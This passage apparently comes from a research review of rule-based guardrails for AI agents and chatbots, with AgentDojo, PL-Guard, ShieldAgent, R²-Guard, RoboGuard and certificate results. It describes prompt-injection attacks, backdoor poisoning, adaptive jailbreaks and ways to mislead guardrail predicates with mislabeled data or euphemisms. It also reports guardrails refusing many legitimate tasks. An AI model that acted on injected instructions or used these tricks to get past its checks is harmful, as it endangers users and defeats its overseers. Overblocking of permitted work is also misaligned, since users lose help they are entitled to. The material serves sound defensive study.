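Other proxies failed in less predictable ways. In the office tasks, the gate treated a file as "named by the user" if its ID appeared in the user's request. Some files had IDs such as 1 and 2, and some requests contained numbered lists, so the gate let an agent delete those files on an attacker's instructions. In a travel task, an agent sent the user's passport and credit card numbers to an email address that the user had named for another purpose. The recipient passed the check, and the rule did not cover the message's contents.

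A stricter proxy can also refuse what the user wants. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the account number appears only in the bill itself. The gate has no way to distinguish that number from one that an attacker has planted in the document, so it refuses both. How often this matters depends on the kind of work:

| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
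|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Four of the five successful travel attacks only made the agent recommend something in its reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The fifth was the calendar event.

Users usually know whom they want to pay, so the rule interferes little with banking tasks, and chance could explain the difference in how many were completed. On Slack, people ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted or reply in a channel where a discussion took place. The agent has to read messages to find the link or channel, and it can find an attacker's link or channel the same way. The rule stopped every attack on Slack, but it made the agent nearly useless there.

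Yu and colleagues suggest that the gate could also accept targets from the workspace's own records, such as existing channels, but they did not test whether this would let attacks back in. A list of existing channels would help with replies to colleagues but not with a link in a colleague's message, because the gate would still have to determine whether the user wanted the agent to open it.

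## Do logical constraints make the learned layer harder to fool?

Where code cannot check a condition, as with the link in a colleague's message, the decision still depends on a model's judgement, but rules may be able to protect that judgement too. Most guardrail rules take the predicates as given and derive a decision from them. A *consistency constraint* connects predicates, for example "a record that contains a customer's full name is not anonymised". To pass off a table of customers' full names as anonymised, an attacker would then have to mislead the model about both whether the table contains full names and whether it is anonymised.

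Suppose a file called "anonymised customers" still lists the customers' names. The model answers each question separately. It gives 0.8 to "anonymised", because of the file name, and 0.9 to "contains a customer's full name". Without a constraint, the exception for anonymised data applies. To use the constraint, software multiplies the scores for each of the four combinations, removes the impossible one and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

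| Anonymised | Contains a full name | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.72 | impossible |
| Yes | No | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| No | Yes | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The attacker falsified one answer, and it contradicted the other. The probability that the file is anonymised falls from 0.80 to 0.29, so the exception no longer applies.

Now suppose the attacker also describes the name column as "made-up names for testing". The model still gives 0.8 to "anonymised" but only 0.1 to "contains a customer's full name". These answers are consistent, so the constraint lowers the first only from 0.80 to 0.78. One misleading description is enough to get past the constraint because the same model uses it to answer both questions.

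A constraint therefore helps most when its predicates rely on different evidence. Ordinary code could compare the column with the company's own customer list, and the column's description would not affect the result. This check would cause some additional false blocks. For instance, the code might mistake a street named after a person for a customer and block an anonymised table.

### How a constraint can spread an error

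*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) uses a small calculation to show that a true constraint can also make an attack worse. A system reads two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, under the constraint that they add up to 5. The first image shows a 1, and the network gives that digit a probability of 90%. The second shows an unclear 4, so the network gives each digit about 25%, slightly more for 4. The system correctly reads 1 and 4, and the constraint raises its confidence in that reading from about 23% to 90%.

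An attacker then alters the first image slightly, so that the network assigns a 90% probability to it being a 2. Without the constraint, the system reads 2 and 4 and gets one digit wrong. The constraint rules out that pair because it adds up to 6, so the system reads 2 and 3 instead, again with 90% confidence, and gets both digits wrong.

If the second image were clear, however, the constraint would correct the altered digit. If the network gave 97% to 4 and 1% to each other digit, the combination of 1 and 4 would score 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for 2 and 3. The constraint favours whichever answer gets the higher probability from the network, so an attacker can succeed by pushing the probability of the false answer high enough.

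The customer table has the same weakness. If the attacker raises "anonymised" to 0.99 and the model gives 0.8 to "contains a customer's full name", the constraint leaves "anonymised" at 0.95 and cuts the full-name score to 0.04, suppressing a correct detection. A safer design would hold the file for a person to check whenever both scores are high, instead of resolving the conflict automatically, although staff would then have to review more legitimate files.

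Teso adds that attackers who know the constraints could use them to choose which input to alter. He gives only a toy example and no experiment, but the example refutes the idea that adding true knowledge always makes a system more robust.

### From road signs to chatbots

The first detailed case for constraints as a defence came from image recognition. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) studied road signs, which attackers can alter so that a neural network misreads them. They added weaker models that recognise clues such as a sign's shape and contents, and linked these to the main network with two kinds of rule. Under a *permissive* rule, the clue is enough to infer the sign. Under a *preventive* rule, the sign implies the clue. "A stop sign is an octagon" is preventive, because the absence of an octagon counts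 against a stop sign.

Each model has a weight, which the system learns from data. The score of a possible answer is the exponential of the total weight of the rules that it satisfies. Suppose the main network has a weight of 2 and the octagon detector a weight of 3. If the network reports a stop sign but the detector finds no octagon, the probability of a stop sign is

e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27

If the detector finds an octagon, both possible answers satisfy the preventive rule, and the probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88.

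The combined system outperformed all the alternatives by a wide margin in tests with physical changes to signs, small changes to images and ordinary image corruption. Some of the attackers knew the models' internals and others did not. The system's accuracy on clean images was similar or better.

Gürel and colleagues also proved that, under conditions they call mild, the combination improves a weighted average of accuracy on clean and attacked images. One assumption is that the models make independent errors for a given true label and type of input (clean or attacked). This is fairly plausible if one model is a neural network and another uses traditional edge detection to find shapes, but much less so if a text guardrail asks one language model several questions about the same text.

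Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, brought the approach to chatbot guardrails. Learned classifiers first score a text on categories such as "self-harm" and "sexual", and on "unsafe" overall. *Indirect* rules connect the categories, for example "instructions for self-harm are self-harm". *Direct* rules connect a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm is unsafe". The system then gives every combination of true and false answers a weight:

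(product of the classifiers' probabilities) × exp(sum of the weights of the satisfied rules)

The first part treats the classifiers' scores as independent, and the rules then adjust the result. A rule can compensate for a mistake in one classifier. Suppose a text scores 0.8 for "self-harm" but only 0.4 for "unsafe", and the direct rule has a weight of 2. The combination "self-harm but not unsafe" breaks the rule. The other three combinations satisfy it, so their probabilities are multiplied by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.68. But the rule can't compensate for wording that misleads both classifiers. If a euphemism lowers both scores to 0.2, the rule raises "unsafe" only to 0.23.

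With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 variables. Kang and Li therefore also built a faster version that groups related categories and reasons about one group at a time.

The R²-Guard paper reports that its system outperformed Llama Guard by 30.2% on a benchmark of toxic chat and by 59.5% against four established attack methods. These figures compare two whole systems and so do not isolate the effect of the rules. In addition, a direct rule with a positive weight can only raise the "unsafe" score, for harmless texts as well as harmful ones. To find out whether the rules make the learned layer harder to fool, a tester would have to compare the same classifiers with and without the rules, at the same rate of false blocks.

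### Which outputs can an attacker reach?

Corallo, Conti and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (September 2026). They trained pairs of systems that used the same image-reading network. In one system, a further learned layer turned the network's output into an answer. The other used a fixed logic program written in DeepProbLog, an extension of the language that PL-Guard uses.

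The researchers attacked both with a *backdoor*, adding a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and giving those images false labels. The trained system then behaves normally until it receives an image with the trigger. This differs from adversarial reframing because a guardrail's users can't usually tamper with its training, but the experiment still measures what logic can do once an attacker controls the perception layer's output.

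In two of the tasks, the system reads a handwritten digit from an image, receives a second number directly, and adds or multiplies the two. The attacker can alter the image but not the second number. In the clothing task, the system identifies a garment that must be compatible with another, known garment. The driving task has no trusted second input. The system identifies 21 features of a traffic scene and chooses what the car should do.

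The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images and tried to force one particular output. The table shows how often this worked on images that the system had read correctly without the trigger. It covers three trigger methods, because a fourth failed against both systems on the digit tasks.

| Task and forced output | Limit set by the logic | Success without logic | Success with logic |
|---|---|---|---|
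| Addition, 9 | 11% | 86–100% | 10% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 60–89% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 93–100% | 91–100% |
| Clothing, bag | 81% | 99–100% | 80–82% |
| Driving, forward and stop | 0% | 42–100% | 0% |
| Driving, forward | 100% | 51–98% | 59–97% |

Corallo and colleagues call the limit *reachability*. If z is what the attacker makes the network report, c is the trusted input and K is the logic program, the reachability of an output y is

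R(y) = max over z of P(K(z, c) = y)

The limit on the attack's success rate is the largest share of cases in which a single false report would produce the output the attacker wants. In the addition task, a false report of 4 gives 9 only when the second number is 5, which happens in about a tenth of cases. In multiplication, an attacker can never get 13, because no two digits multiply to 13. But anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a false report of zero always works when the attacker wants zero. The limit assumes that the trigger produces the same false report every time.

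The network learned the trigger despite the logic. Its internal activations formed a separate cluster for triggered images even when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data. The protection came from the logic program, which could not turn the network's false prediction into the output the attacker had chosen.

Logic offered much less protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. With a patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on addition with logic and 98% without it. On driving, it succeeded 96% of the time with logic and 95% without it. The main exception was multiplication, where one trigger method succeeded 83% of the time without logic but only 0.6% with it.

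An attacker usually wants a guardrail to give permission, which every useful guardrail must be able to do. An exception predicate can determine the result by itself, like a zero in multiplication. If personal data may leave the company once anonymised, a false "anonymised" label permits the transfer whatever the other facts are. Adding a trusted condition reduces what the attacker can reach. For example, if code also checks that the recipient is on a list of approved partners, the false label no longer helps to send data to a stranger. The benefit is smaller than in the digit tasks, where the attacker could not choose the second number, because an employee can often choose the recipient.

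### Tests in which the attacker adapts

A *static* test uses attacks prepared without reference to the defence, while in an *adaptive* test the attacker observes the defence and revises the attack. The difference matters because, as Gürel and colleagues point out, attackers later defeated many defences for image classifiers by adapting to them. Three guardrails that combine rules with language models were tested in very different ways.

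The test of PL-Guard was static, because XSTest's prompts are fixed. Chatterji and colleagues also ran the chatbot without a guardrail, which shows how much PL-Guard and the judge each changed:

| System | Harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts | Refusals of 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% (44) | 2.0% (5) |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) |

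PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but also refused 23 more safe prompts. A language model graded these answers. A cruder check that searched for typical refusal phrases counted full or partial refusals on 34.0% of safe prompts for PL-Guard and 15.2% for the judge. Chatterji and colleagues consider that check unreliable because it also counts answers that merely contain a warning.

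With 16 predicates in the policy, only one harmful answer remained, so the benchmark could hardly have shown a further gain in safety from expanding to 24. But 36 refusals of safe prompts also remained, and the extra predicates did not reduce them.

PL-Guard is also weak evidence about consistency, because the rules in its 4- and 16-predicate policies connect predicates to verdicts but not to one another. Adding a constraint would not have helped with the request for another person's official record, because the scores for "harmful" (0.060) and "benign context" (0.469) did not contradict each other. A rule that the two could not both be true would have lowered the "harmful" score further, to 0.033.

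ShieldAgent does include rules that connect facts. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, had GPT-4o extract rules from policy documents and sort them into action rules, which limit what an agent may do, and "physical rules", which describe how facts about the system fit together. A physical rule might be that a cancelled order cannot also be awaiting delivery. When an agent proposes an action, a language model plans how to check each relevant predicate, and tools supply true or false values. The guardrail then compares how well the situation satisfies the weighted rules with the action and without it:

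P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

ShieldAgent allows the action if this condition holds, and ε sets how strict the guardrail is. The predicates about the system already have fixed values, so a physical rule that doesn't mention the action contributes equally to both sides and cannot change which is larger. ShieldAgent can still report the contradiction as a broken rule, but the published formula does not use the contradiction to correct a false predicate.

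The ShieldAgent paper compares its system with a simpler method in which GPT-4o checked every rule in turn and blocked the action if it flagged any as broken. ShieldAgent raised accuracy from about 82% to 90–92% and cut the rate of false blocks from 15–18% to 4–6%. But it also had better tools and a memory of earlier checks, so its rule structure may explain only part of the improvement.

In these tests, the attackers tried to make the protected agent break a policy by planting misleading examples in its memory or altering the web pages it read. ShieldAgent had to recognise the resulting actions. The attackers did not adapt to ShieldAgent or choose actions or web pages to make it assign a false value to a predicate.

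RoboGuard is the only one of the three that was tested against an adaptive attacker. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safeguard for robots whose plans come from a language model. A second language model receives fixed safety rules and the robot's current map of its surroundings, but not the user's request. If the map shows a person in the hallway, the second model might write a formal requirement never to drive to that person. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan against the requirements. Calling the person a "target marker" in the request would not change the map on which the requirement is based.

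An automated attack on the robot succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The researchers then let the attacking model revise its prompts against the guarded robot, with increasing access:

| What the adaptive attacker could observe | Unsafe plans carried out |
|---|---|
| The guardrail's inputs and outputs | 2.5% |
| Also the robot's map | 2.9% |
| Also the guardrail's formal requirements, but not the map | 3.8% |
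| Both the map and the guardrail's internal state | 5.2% |

Full access roughly doubled the attacker's success rate, but the rate stayed far below 92.3%. Each row covers 210 trials. An attack used only about 15 calls to a language model, so a more persistent attacker might do better. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, although the researchers tested only ten kinds.

The second model sometimes wrote the wrong requirements. In one office setting, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the requirements directly. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupts the robot's perception could make RoboGuard produce the wrong requirements. In the tests, the attacker could read the map but not change it. The results are therefore good evidence for keeping the attacker's words away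 from the model that applies the safety rules, but they provide little evidence about whether constraints between predicates can repair corrupted facts.

### Right decisions from wrong predicates

Even a system that makes the right decision in every test may have learned the wrong meanings for its predicates. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review this problem, known as a *reasoning shortcut*, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its developers train it only on whether it should have stopped, it may learn to report "red light" for pedestrians too, and still stop whenever it should.

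The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The car mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, detects no pedestrians, and drives on.

A data guardrail could fail in the same way. Suppose it blocks any file that contains personal data or a trade secret, and its developers train the perception layer only on the final decisions. The model may learn to label both kinds of file as "personal data" without making a wrong decision. If the company later allows personal data to leave with the customer's consent, the guardrail could also release a file of product designs with a customer's consent. A consistency constraint might not reveal the error, because the false predicates still satisfy the rules.

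The most direct remedy is to train on labeled examples of each predicate, which is effective but takes a lot of labeling effort. Training on several tasks that treat the predicates differently also helps. Identifying which predicates are in doubt takes less effort. One method trains several models that reach the right decisions but interpret the predicates differently. Where the models disagree about a predicate, its meaning is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten models are enough in practice.

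A single model that treats predicates as independent usually cannot represent this kind of doubt. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of two statements is true but not which one. The model should give each possibility 50%. If it gives each statement an independent probability of 50%, it assigns 25% to both being true and 25% to both being false, which the evidence rules out. PL-Guard's solver also treats its predicate scores as independent.

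The problem may be less severe for guardrails such as PL-Guard, which use a ready-made language model to evaluate each predicate. Marconato and colleagues expect broad training to teach models many useful distinctions, but they urge caution, citing work in which language models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task and reached high accuracy with concepts that did not mean what their names suggested. A tool such as SCOPE, which revises its predicates after wrong verdicts, could also end up with predicates that don't match their names if developers check only the verdicts.

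### What a certificate covers

Testing can find wordings that fool a classifier, but it can't show that none exist. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a guardrail classifier catches a whole region of harmful inputs. They defined that region inside the model because nobody has a workable mathematical definition of "all the ways to phrase a harmful request".

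A classifier of this type first converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers collected these numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

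z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where the wᵢ are the weights and b is the constant. If the score at this worst point is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, and the proof is exact.

For example, suppose two numbers have weights 2 and −1, and the constant is 0. If the first number lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8, the lowest total is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. That converts to a score of about 0.55, so a threshold of 0.5 catches every input in these ranges. If the second number can reach 1.2, the lowest total is −0.2, the score drops to about 0.45, and the proof fails.

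The proof failed for all three classifiers the researchers trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It also failed with several smaller boxes. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test, so a perfect test result did not guarantee that the proof would succeed. The failure is less surprising given that some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already scored as low as 0.002, and no box that contains a missed text can pass. The worst point in a box also may not correspond to any real text, and the method cannot convert it back into words.

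The researchers therefore calculated a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They fitted a statistical distribution to the toxic texts' numbers and computed how much of it lies above the threshold. They did this for a threshold that balances the two kinds of error and for a stricter one that catches every toxic text in a test set. The same test set, which included 100 harmless texts, gives the rate of false blocks:

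| Classifier | Certified share, balanced threshold | False blocks | Certified share, strict threshold | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |

At the balanced threshold, GPT-2 has a higher certified share than Llama but produces eight times as many false blocks. BERT reaches 100% only by blocking most harmless texts. The certified share is therefore of little use as a measure of security unless it is reported with the false-block rate.

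The certificate covers only the classifier's last step and the kinds of harm in the sample, here toxic language. Kezins and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about how the rest of the model converts text into numbers. A euphemism works by changing those numbers. If new wording moves a harmful text outside the region the researchers modelled, the certificate does not apply to it. The percentages also describe texts drawn at random from the modelled distribution, whereas an attacker would search for those the classifier misses.
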